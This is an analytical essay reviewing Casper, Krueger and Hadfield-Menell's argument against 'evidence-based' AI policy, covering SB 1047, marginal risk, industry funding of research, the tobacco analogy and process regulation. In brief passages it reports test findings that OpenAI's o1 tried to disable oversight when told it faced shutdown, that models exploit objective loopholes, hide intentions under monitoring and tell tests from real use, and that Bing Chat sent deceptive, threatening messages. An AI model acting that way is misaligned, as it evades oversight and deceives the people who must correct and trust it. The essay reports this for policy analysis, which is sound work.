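# Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell on the pitfalls of "evidence-based" AI policy

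## The essay and the calls for evidence it answered

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, is an essay about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence while they still know little about its dangers. All three are computer scientists who work on AI safety. Casper was then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Hadfield-Menell is a professor, and Krueger is a professor at the University of Montreal. They posted the essay on the preprint server arXiv on 13 February 2025 and later revised it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, published a nearly identical version as a blog post, and they had a poster slot there on 23 April 2025. In the poster's abstract, they describe 16 regulatory goals and a comparison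 of six jurisdictions. The revised essay has 15 goals and adds South Korea to the comparison.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticize a position that its defenders call evidence-based AI policy, which holds that AI regulation, especially regulation that is hard to reverse, should rest on strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They object to how strong this evidence must be before a government acts, not to wanting evidence. Developers hold much of the relevant information about their own systems and have little reason to publish the unflattering parts. A government that waits for strong evidence before passing any rule therefore also delays the rules that would make developers disclose what they know, so the evidence doesn't arrive. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce information.

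That conclusion depends on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do their work, for example through duties to document, register and report. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues write that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation.

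### The fight over SB 1047

Much of the talk about evidence grew out of a dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. The law firm Covington & Burling listed annual third-party safety audits, the ability to shut a model down, detailed safety protocols and incident reporting among the bill's requirements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought its safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

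On 7 August 2024 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig endorsed the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it contained no licensing regime. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill.

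Lofgren made the evidence objection most fully in her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She argued that the bill attached legal liability to standards and tests that did not exist yet, so no developer could confirm with confidence that a system would not cause a "critical harm". She also thought the bill focused on the wrong dangers. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She feared that companies would stop releasing models openly if they were held responsible for other people's misuse of them. She supported some parts of the bill, including its protection for whistleblowers.

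Four days later, Wiener disputed several of these claims in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). By then the bill's critics included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress (Roll Call, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Casper and colleagues quote Newsom as a representative of evidence-based policy, but he is a weaker example of the wait-for-proof attitude than their excerpt suggests. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, mainly objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used to develop them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill would burden large ones even in trivial uses. He did insist that a Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but in the first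 half of that sentence, which the essay replaces with an ellipsis, he grants that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". Elsewhere in the message he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The essay also inserts the words "we need" before a phrase about risk management practices rooted in science and fact, though Newsom was describing work that experts were already doing. He did, however, refuse a framework that lacked what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities.

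Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) that Newsom sought that analysis from outside researchers, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). Five days before the veto, she and sixteen co-authors had also published an article that became the essay's main example.

### Marginal risk, unknown probabilities and missing harms

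In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, because significant legislation can do more harm than good when its makers do not understand the risk it addresses. They propose measuring marginal risk, which is the risk an AI system adds beyond that of existing technology, such as a search engine. If a chatbot explains how to culture a dangerous microbe, its marginal risk depends on how much further a malicious user gets with the chatbot than with a search engine and a library. Without this comparison, legislators may blame AI for a danger that would be just as large if the model did not exist.

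Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, redefined marginal risk in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) as a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". His example is the internet worm, which forced governments to rethink computer security. The earlier definition treats marginal risk as a quantity, so a small amount might justify a small rule, but under Casado's there is no marginal risk until someone has already made the case for a new kind of policy. His argument does have a serious basis, since decades of law already apply to computer systems, including AI, and some past attempts to go further, such as mandatory back doors in encryption, failed and may have weakened security. He adds that earlier fears did not come true, citing OpenAI's GPT-2, which many people thought too dangerous to release, and the deepfakes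 that were supposed to swing the 2024 US election.

Casado's view that the marginal risks were still a matter of "research questions and hypotheticals" has held up less well. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) could cite growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. It also reported that several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This second finding is weaker than a demonstration of risk, so a policy of waiting for demonstrated marginal risk would give it no weight.

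The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize a different kind of evidence, the probabilities that people attach to an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote a line from Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* saying that no past data exist with which to calibrate such predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor make the full argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but human extinction through AI has none. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a trustworthy model, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and its governance. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting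 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

A good track record cannot settle whom to believe either, because a forecaster can overstate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always states the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%, and who therefore rates a one-in-a-million event at one in a hundred. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about 1% of events, and the penalty for the error on those is tiny. The gap between their average scores is of the order of 0.01 squared under the logarithmic score and 0.01 cubed under the Brier score, two common ways of grading forecasts. Gaps that small are hard to distinguish from chance, so an evaluator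 would need around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead.

The argument is strong against a law justified by a numerical estimate of the risk, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small. A reader who commented beneath the article pointed out that if nobody can estimate the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary either. Their advice is milder than the essay's summary, which says they favour a noncommittal approach. They write that governments should not "do nothing" and should choose policies that help on balance even if the risk turns out to be negligible. A duty to report incidents could well pass that test.

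Jacob Helberg's objection concerns present harm. Late in 2024 Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of the data company Palantir and had reportedly advised Donald Trump's campaign on AI, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2024). Casper and colleagues quote him as calling action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem", because no massive evidence of such discrimination had appeared. It is reasonable to expect lawmakers to be able to point to the harm they mean to remedy. But the letter from Lofgren, whom the essay lists alongside Helberg, gives discrimination as an example of a harm with ample evidence behind it.

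Casper and colleagues describe the people they quote as a diverse coalition whose members do not always agree, and warn against "jumping to conclusions from quotes out of context". They say the coalition shares a wish to avoid highly committal policy without compelling evidence.

### Are the four milestones too vague?

Bommasani and colleagues end their article with four milestones for researchers and policymakers:

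1. a taxonomy of the ways in which AI can cause harm;
2. research on the marginal risk of AI for each of them;
3. a taxonomy of possible policy interventions;
4. a blueprint that matches candidate policies to conditions that may arise in society.

The blueprint is the most original of these. It would pair each condition, such as a specific model capability or demonstrated harm, with a response. People who disagree about how likely a large AI-assisted cyberattack is could still agree on what to do if models reached a given level of skill.

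Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", since nobody could tell when someone had reached them. They argue that, on a generous reading, others have already reached them. The AI Risk Repository, a public database that sorts the AI risks discussed in the literature, was online before the article appeared and looks like a taxonomy of risks. Studies of marginal risk exist for several domains, and the last two milestones describe the early stages of any effort to regulate. They also worry that industry could use such vague goals as a pretext for delay, and they object that five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to industry.

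This criticism of the milestones is fair, because they have no deadline, no responsible body and no test of completion. Casado's post partly supports the worry about misuse, since he invokes academic experts to argue for holding off and never mentions transparency rules.

The charge fits the rest of the article less well. Bommasani and colleagues write there that transparency requirements for advanced models would make risk analysis easier. They suggest that a registry of capable models might help, and ask for "adverse event reporting", a system for recording how people have misused AI and with what consequences. They also want testing for dangerous capabilities before release and monitoring afterwards. The essay's 15 objectives include counterparts to all of these proposals. Casper and colleagues acknowledge most of the overlap in a footnote, but reply that the article gives regulators no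 particular role in any of them. This reply is mostly right about the registry, which the article says only "might" improve transparency, and about incident reports, whose recipient the article doesn't specify. The reply is harder to defend for transparency requirements, because somebody must have the power to impose them.

### The evidence dilemma

The two sides also share a description of the problem. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) named it the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. AI can advance so fast and unexpectedly that policymakers must often decide before a large body of evidence exists. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible.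 Casper and Bommasani both contributed to that report, and the experts Newsom had convened quoted its account of the dilemma in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

The writing group for the 2026 edition includes Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor, and Narayanan is among the senior advisers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues keep the dilemma but reword it. They now warn that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but that a government which holds out for conclusive data may expose people to serious harm. They add that evidence about risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. They also find that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so more time does not guarantee better evidence, and dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

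Both editions treat acting early as a single option with a single downside, whereas Casper and colleagues distinguish between kinds of early action. A mistaken ban may do great harm, but a mistaken reporting requirement creates some paperwork and yields information in the meantime. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues had made a similar suggestion, writing that early warning systems might reduce the dilemma, including schemes that trigger predetermined safeguards when new evidence of a risk emerges.

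Bommasani and colleagues could accept much of this, since they ask for strong evidence only where policy is "highly committal". But they never define that phrase, and how committal a policy is doesn't depend simply on whether it is substantive or process regulation. A ban that expires after a year is substantive but easy to undo, while a permanent system of compulsory audits is process regulation and may be hard to remove. SB 1047 combined audits and incident reports with liability and a shutdown requirement, and its opponents called for evidence when objecting to the bill as a whole.

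The disagreement is clearest over who a transparency rule should cover. Existing rules used compute thresholds, meaning they applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Bommasani and colleagues saw "no solid evidence" for the thresholds chosen and wanted more rigorous studies to set the criteria. Casper and colleagues would accept a rough threshold for process rules, because the worst they expect from a badly placed one is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

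## Why the authors distrust the existing evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence isn't a fair sample of what AI does. If they are right, rules that produce new evidence matter more. They describe six biases in what companies and researchers publish, and conclude that a government that acts only on published findings will systematically neglect certain harms. The support they offer is stronger for some of these biases than for others.

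### What companies disclose

The clearest bias is selective disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that could browse the web. Users found that it occasionally produced deceptive, aggressive or even threatening messages. Nobody was harmed, and Microsoft fixed the problems, but it never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. Such a report would have helped other researchers, but it wouldn't have served Microsoft's public relations. Casper and colleagues add that before 2020 most leading developers shared their code, models and methods, but have since become more secretive.

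Developers do publish some unflattering findings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites OpenAI's finding that its model o1 tried to disable the oversight mechanism 5% of the time when testers led it to believe that they were monitoring it and would shut it down if it acted on its goal. OpenAI researchers also found that advanced models exploit loopholes in their objectives and may learn to hide their intentions if developers monitor their written reasoning during training.

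Developers reveal much less about how they reduce risks and what effects their models have once in use. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers averaged 31% for the first and 15% for the second. Developers can have genuine security or competitive reasons for withholding information. But even an outside evaluation is hard to judge unless readers know how much time and access the evaluators had before release, and whether the developer paid them.

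OpenAI's findings are evidence that developers don't hide everything unflattering. The low scores fit the essay's narrower claim that developers choose what to reveal and outsiders can't tell what is missing.

### Harms that researchers tend to miss

Some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make hostile statements about a demographic group, but the same model may still describe different groups in subtly different language. Benchmarks, the standardised tests researchers use to compare models, can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many benchmarks meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly reflected its general capability. On such a test, a developer could get a better safety score just by building a more capable model.

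Academics neglect some of these harms almost as much as companies do. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), papers on high-risk uses of AI after release, such as medical ones, made up 6% of the academic papers examined and 4% of the corporate ones. Only 16 academic and 6 corporate papers dealt with behavioural topics, and none covered addiction to AI systems or people's relationships with them.

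A record of success can hide a danger too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty. The example doesn't quite fit the essay's point, though, because the engineers gave too little weight to evidence they had, whereas there might be no evidence beforehand of an entirely new kind of AI disaster.

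It also matters who does the research. White and Asian men who speak English dominate the field, and Western debates about fairness often centre on race and gender. In India, which has 22 official languages, caste, religion and region matter as well, so a test designed in California may miss ways a model treats Indians unfairly. In *Smokescreen*, an AI Frontiers article that follows the essay closely, Hiscott (2025) quotes a 2022 paper on India in which models that classify the sentiment of a text gave different results depending on regional, religious and caste identities.

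### What influential papers value

Casper and colleagues suspect that AI researchers are predisposed to produce more evidence of benefits than of harms. Their main support is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), which covers the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Casper and colleagues date the sample "from 2008 to 2019", but it includes no papers from 2010 to 2017.

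Birhane and colleagues annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, noting every property that the text presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and efficiency in 84%, while no paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. 68% mentioned no social need or effect. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned them, and the other 98% did neither. Company influence also grew, with corporate authors on 24% of the papers from 2008 and 2009 and 55% of those from 2018 and 2019.

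Judging what a sentence presents as valuable takes some interpretation. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time, but their agreement score after correcting for chance was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. Birhane and colleagues also chose the papers for their influence and don't claim that the percentages hold for other years or conferences.

The larger problem is inferring gaps in the evidence from the values expressed in papers. Conference papers are short, and someone who proposes a faster training method may leave out its social effects without having any view on them. Other researchers may be studying those effects. The newest papers in the sample also date from 2019, before ChatGPT and much of today's research on AI safety. The essay's suspicion that the field finds too few harms is plausible, but Birhane and colleagues did not test it.

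### Industry money

The remaining bias the essay describes is industry's entanglement with research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) used public websites and CVs to check whether tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. They then checked for any financial tie, including support during graduate study, consulting and internships. They did the same for professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015.

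| Group | Tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 professors | Direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| All 267 professors | Any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| 49 authors on AI ethics | Direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| 49 authors on AI ethics | Any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

The 84% and 97% figures exclude everyone whose record was incomplete. This probably inflates them, because a single grant on a website is enough for a "yes", while a "no" requires a fairly full CV. If the published records are accurate, the true share of professors with any tie could be anywhere from 47% to 91%. Abdalla and Abdalla also warn that elite universities attract more industry money, so their results don't generalise to all academics. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell omit these qualifications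 when they say that the "large majority" of computer science faculty have had such ties.

A funding tie does not prove that a finding is biased. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, and they say they cannot prove any intention to influence academia. They believe that funding distorts research regardless of intention, as it has in other fields. They point out that Google used the same reasoning when it questioned the work of one of its critics, the Campaign for Accountability, because Google's rival Oracle funded the group.

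Funding can bias a body of research even if every scientist is honest. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how a company can fund scientists whose methods or opinions already suit it, without interfering in their work. The money helps those scientists publish more and rise to positions of influence. Choices about statistics matter too. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being. In later research on the 2020 election, in which Meta collaborated, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The researchers treated this result as not significant because correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, which would still have met the threshold in the well-being study. The correction is good practice, and the fault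 lies in using a looser threshold for findings that favor the company.

More direct evidence comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, but readers could identify a tie in only 20% of the articles. Industry ties were unusually common in work on how users share misinformation and rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that funding caused it.

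Newer data on AI research itself cover how often industry-funded papers are cited, not whether their results were slanted. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers. This is far below the shares in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, because acknowledgments record funding for a single paper rather than ties over a whole career. Of the industry-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none.

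*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against the idea that industry supplies regulators with large numbers of favourable studies. Tran and colleagues extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for the view that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, it did not examine who had paid for the cited research, so industry could still influence that research by funding it.

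### The charge against the 2024 article

Casper and colleagues extend their worry about industry to the article by Bommasani and colleagues, and name the five authors whose company ties it did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect, including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. In October 2024, Bommasani and colleagues added a disclaimer that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but it did not name the companies.

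The same 17 people and three new co-authors published a follow-up article in *Science* in July 2025, with a much fuller statement that lists company positions for Li, Liang and Stoica. The statement also includes ties missing from the essay's count, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting for the chipmaker Nvidia, though these may have begun after the first article. Pineau and Varoquaux have no entry, but they may have left their company posts by then.

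Readers of a political article should know about such interests, and the criticism of the 2024 version is justified, but it doesn't refute the article's argument. Liang and Bommasani had also helped write the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the essay itself relies on that index to show that developers have become more selective about what they publish.

### The "deny and delay playbook"

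Calls for more evidence also remind Casper and colleagues of earlier debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook", an industry facing regulation pushes biased science that casts doubt on a risk, then argues in the media that there isn't enough evidence to act. They find this pattern in those debates, drawing on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

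Tobacco is the best-documented case. Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. That year the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with those who protect public health, and set up a committee to fund independent research. By 1986 its successor reported more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this research was good, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

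Meanwhile, the companies' own research had confirmed the harm. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964, and the first regulation came in 1966, twelve years after the advertisement. It required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning.

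To show how little the rhetoric has changed, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell black out the giveaway words in three quotations and ask readers to guess the speakers, who are named in a footnote. A cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, writing to Newsom about AI in 2024, thought that a precaution might be justified, but that "current evidence suggests otherwise". Fred Singer, who opposed climate action in a 1990 paper, found the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

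The quiz is effective, but it leaves out the evidence each speaker had, which a reader would need to judge them. The doctor was wrong because the evidence against smoking was already strong by 1965. Someone resisting a false alarm could have used the same words and been right.

The essay closes with S. J. Green, who was head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 70s and helped run its campaign of delay. After he broke with the company, Green wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". He thought lawmakers should do what is reasonable in the circumstances. Green's claim is stronger than Casper and colleagues' position, because they accept that limited understanding can sometimes justify postponing substantive regulation.

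### Does the comparison hold?

Tobacco companies concealed strong evidence that their product was already killing people. The strength of the evidence about AI varies with the harm. In June 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found clear evidence of harms such as scams, bias and privacy violations, but called the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control partial, though growing. Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could arise within months. Models had behaved deceptively in tests, but the report calls the effects "currently benign" and says only that they may foreshadow future harm.

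Fossil fuels are a closer match for AI because the companies played down a forecast when most of the damage was still to come, as it would be with the worst AI risks. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and expected carbon dioxide levels to rise by a quarter by 2000. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

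Some people who commented on the draft of the California report argued that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were, since they publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and release frameworks for handling risk. The experts who wrote the report say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives. They add that it remains to be seen whether the companies' public declarations come with real accountability. Abdalla and Abdalla say openly that they also made the comparison so that readers' "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money would lead them to look at technology money more critically.

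AI developers themselves warn of catastrophe, which no tobacco company did. Laura Hiscott concedes that this limits the analogy but replies that the warnings need not be altruistic. Under what the article calls a "cynical interpretation", industry leaders stress the danger to present themselves as the only people who can handle it, so that regulators rely on them for guidance. Casper may have written this reply, because AI Frontiers' website lists the article under that name, although the magazine's newsletter credits Hiscott.

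This account of companies' motives is hard to test, because if reassurance and alarm both count as signs of self-interest, nothing a company says could count against it. A simpler answer is that a company can warn about AI in general and still withhold the details outsiders would need to judge its own models.

Another problem is that tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change are all cases in which the people raising the alarm were right. A fair test would also include false alarms, such as the fears about GPT-2 that Casado cites. If companies demand more evidence whenever they face regulation, whether or not the danger is real, a legislator can infer nothing about the danger from that demand. The history of tobacco is a good reason not to take an industry's doubts at face value, but it doesn't make the feared harm any more likely.

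Ozone and climate research are also a better precedent in a way that doesn't depend on bad faith. Casper and colleagues quote Oreskes and Conway's observation that scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction motivated people to check. These are again predictions that came true, and climate scientists could build on well-tested physics, whereas nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop. Still, a prediction doesn't have to be certain to be worth checking. Atmospheric scientists could measure the atmosphere themselves, but much of what AI researchers would need to check is inside the companies.

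## Rules that would produce evidence

Casper and colleagues want governments to make companies hand over the evidence they hold, rather than wait for them to publish it. They think that ignorance about AI risks strengthens the case for requiring disclosure.

Suppose nobody knows whether a common food additive harms people. It can be sensible to wait before banning it, because a ban might raise food prices needlessly. But not knowing is also a reason to make manufacturers list the additive on the packet, because researchers can then compare people who eat it with people who don't. If everyone already knew the additive was harmless, nobody would learn anything from the label. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell view process regulation of AI the same way, and add that governments tend to underinvest in seeking evidence when they design institutions.

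### When a reporting rule pays for itself

The inference holds only under certain conditions, as an example with hypothetical numbers that are not from the paper shows. Suppose a ban would do 10 units of harm to society and would prevent 100 if the danger is real, but the chance of that is only 5%. Banning now would prevent 5 units of expected harm and cause 10, so it would do more harm than good in expectation.

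Now suppose a reporting rule costs 1 and always reveals the truth in time. The government then bans the technology only if the danger is real, which saves 100 − 10 = 90 in one case out of twenty. The expected gain is

0.05 × (100 − 10) − 1 = 3.5.

If the reports reveal the truth only a fifth of the time, and the government otherwise does nothing, the gain before costs falls from 4.5 to 0.9 and the rule produces a net loss of 0.1. With these numbers, the rule breaks even at about 22%. The argument therefore holds only if reports are cheap, informative and timely.

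Even a perfect reporting rule loses money in this example if the danger has less than about a 1.1% chance of being real, and as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody can estimate such chances well. But one report can reveal many dangers. If the same rule would uncover any of ten separate dangers, each with a 0.5% chance of being real, the expected gain is again 3.5. This is a good reason to prefer rules that don't presuppose a particular danger, or are "risk-agnostic", as Casper and colleagues call theirs.

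### The 15 objectives

One of the essay's objectives is an AI governance institute, a public body that would research risks, evaluate systems and recommend good practice. Nine others are duties to document. They would fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Such a company would have to:

- register its frontier systems with a government body, including systems it doesn't plan to release;
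- record the intended uses and behavior of each system, along with basic facts such as its scale;
- assess the risks itself and report the results;
- commission an independent assessment, with a report on the assessors' access, methods and findings, and disclose any "safe harbor" policy that protects outside researchers who test its systems;
- report on the risks its systems pose to society and what it is doing to reduce them;
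- monitor its systems after release and report periodically on their uses and effects;
- describe its security measures in general terms that would not help an attacker;
- document its computing resources, including who provides them and where they are;
- document whether it has procedures for shutting its systems down, and which.

Two objectives concern accountability. The public would see redacted versions of these documents while the authorities would see everything, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of similar developers. The remaining three objectives are watermarks or other labels on AI-generated content, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and prompt reports of substantial incidents.

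Casper and colleagues describe all their proposed objectives as process-based and "fully risk-agnostic". Several are process-based because they are carefully worded. For example, a developer with no shutdown procedure could meet the essay's objective on shutdown by disclosing that it has none, while SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

Other items are harder to classify. A compulsory watermark changes the product, because a company can no longer offer an image generator that leaves its pictures unmarked. A compulsory outside assessment could hold up a release if qualified assessors are scarce, and a duty to set up monitoring requires a company to do more than document what it already does. The list also isn't entirely neutral between risks. Shutdown procedures matter mostly to people who worry about losing control of AI, and labels to people who worry about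 deception. The list is still much closer to nutrition labels than to ingredient bans, but some items could do harm if they turn out to be mistaken.

### The 7D effect

Developers could meet most of these duties with empty paperwork. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues rely on what they call the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds", or the 7D effect. Discoverable documents are ones the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see. A developer that must record dangers where courts and the public can find them has a reason to deal with those dangers first.

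Without such a duty, companies have a reason not to record dangers. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a boy was severely burned when a family friend's Ford Pinto caught fire after a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. That knowledge helped the plaintiffs win punitive damages, and a California appeals court upheld an award of $3.5 million in 1981. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also quote a 2016 legal guide, which warns that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises".

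The essay's safeguards against empty paperwork are public access and comparison in court. A regulator with the unredacted documents can notice that a test is missing, and a judge can compare a thin risk assessment with a rival's thorough one. A developer that did less than its peers would be more likely to lose in court, so each company's improvements would press the others to improve.

This works only if courts reward candor. A company that looks hard for dangers will write down more of them, and a jury might hold the longer list against it. Lawyers could also word every assessment so vaguely that it reveals nothing.

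American aviation gets frank reports by protecting the people who make them. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration does not use them to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation can also usually avoid a penalty for it. This system reduces the risk of admitting a danger, rather than increasing the risk of hiding one as the 7D effect does.

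Governments could combine the two. Aircraft operators must report accidents, and an AI law could likewise hold companies liable for harm while protecting employees who report near misses. The essay's whistleblower objective comes close, but it covers people who report violations of the regulations, and a near miss may not violate any.

### The February 2025 scorecard

In the revised essay, Casper and colleagues compare seven jurisdictions against the 15 objectives. Their marks add up as follows:

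| Jurisdiction | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 (1 only proposed) | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 (all only proposed) | 3 (all only proposed) | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 (both only proposed) | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

No jurisdiction had adopted the proposal to compare documents in court. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom each received a full mark only for having a governance institute, and those institutes depended largely on developers' cooperation. The totals are a rough guide because they give an institute the same weight as a duty to report incidents. They also credit the EU with duties that had not yet begun to apply.

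Brazil's bill had passed the Senate in December 2024 but was not yet law, and the revised essay correctly describes its provisions as proposed. The conference version appears to treat them as enacted. The bill is still pending almost two years later. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections. In October, the bill was before the Chamber of Deputies with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there in early November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

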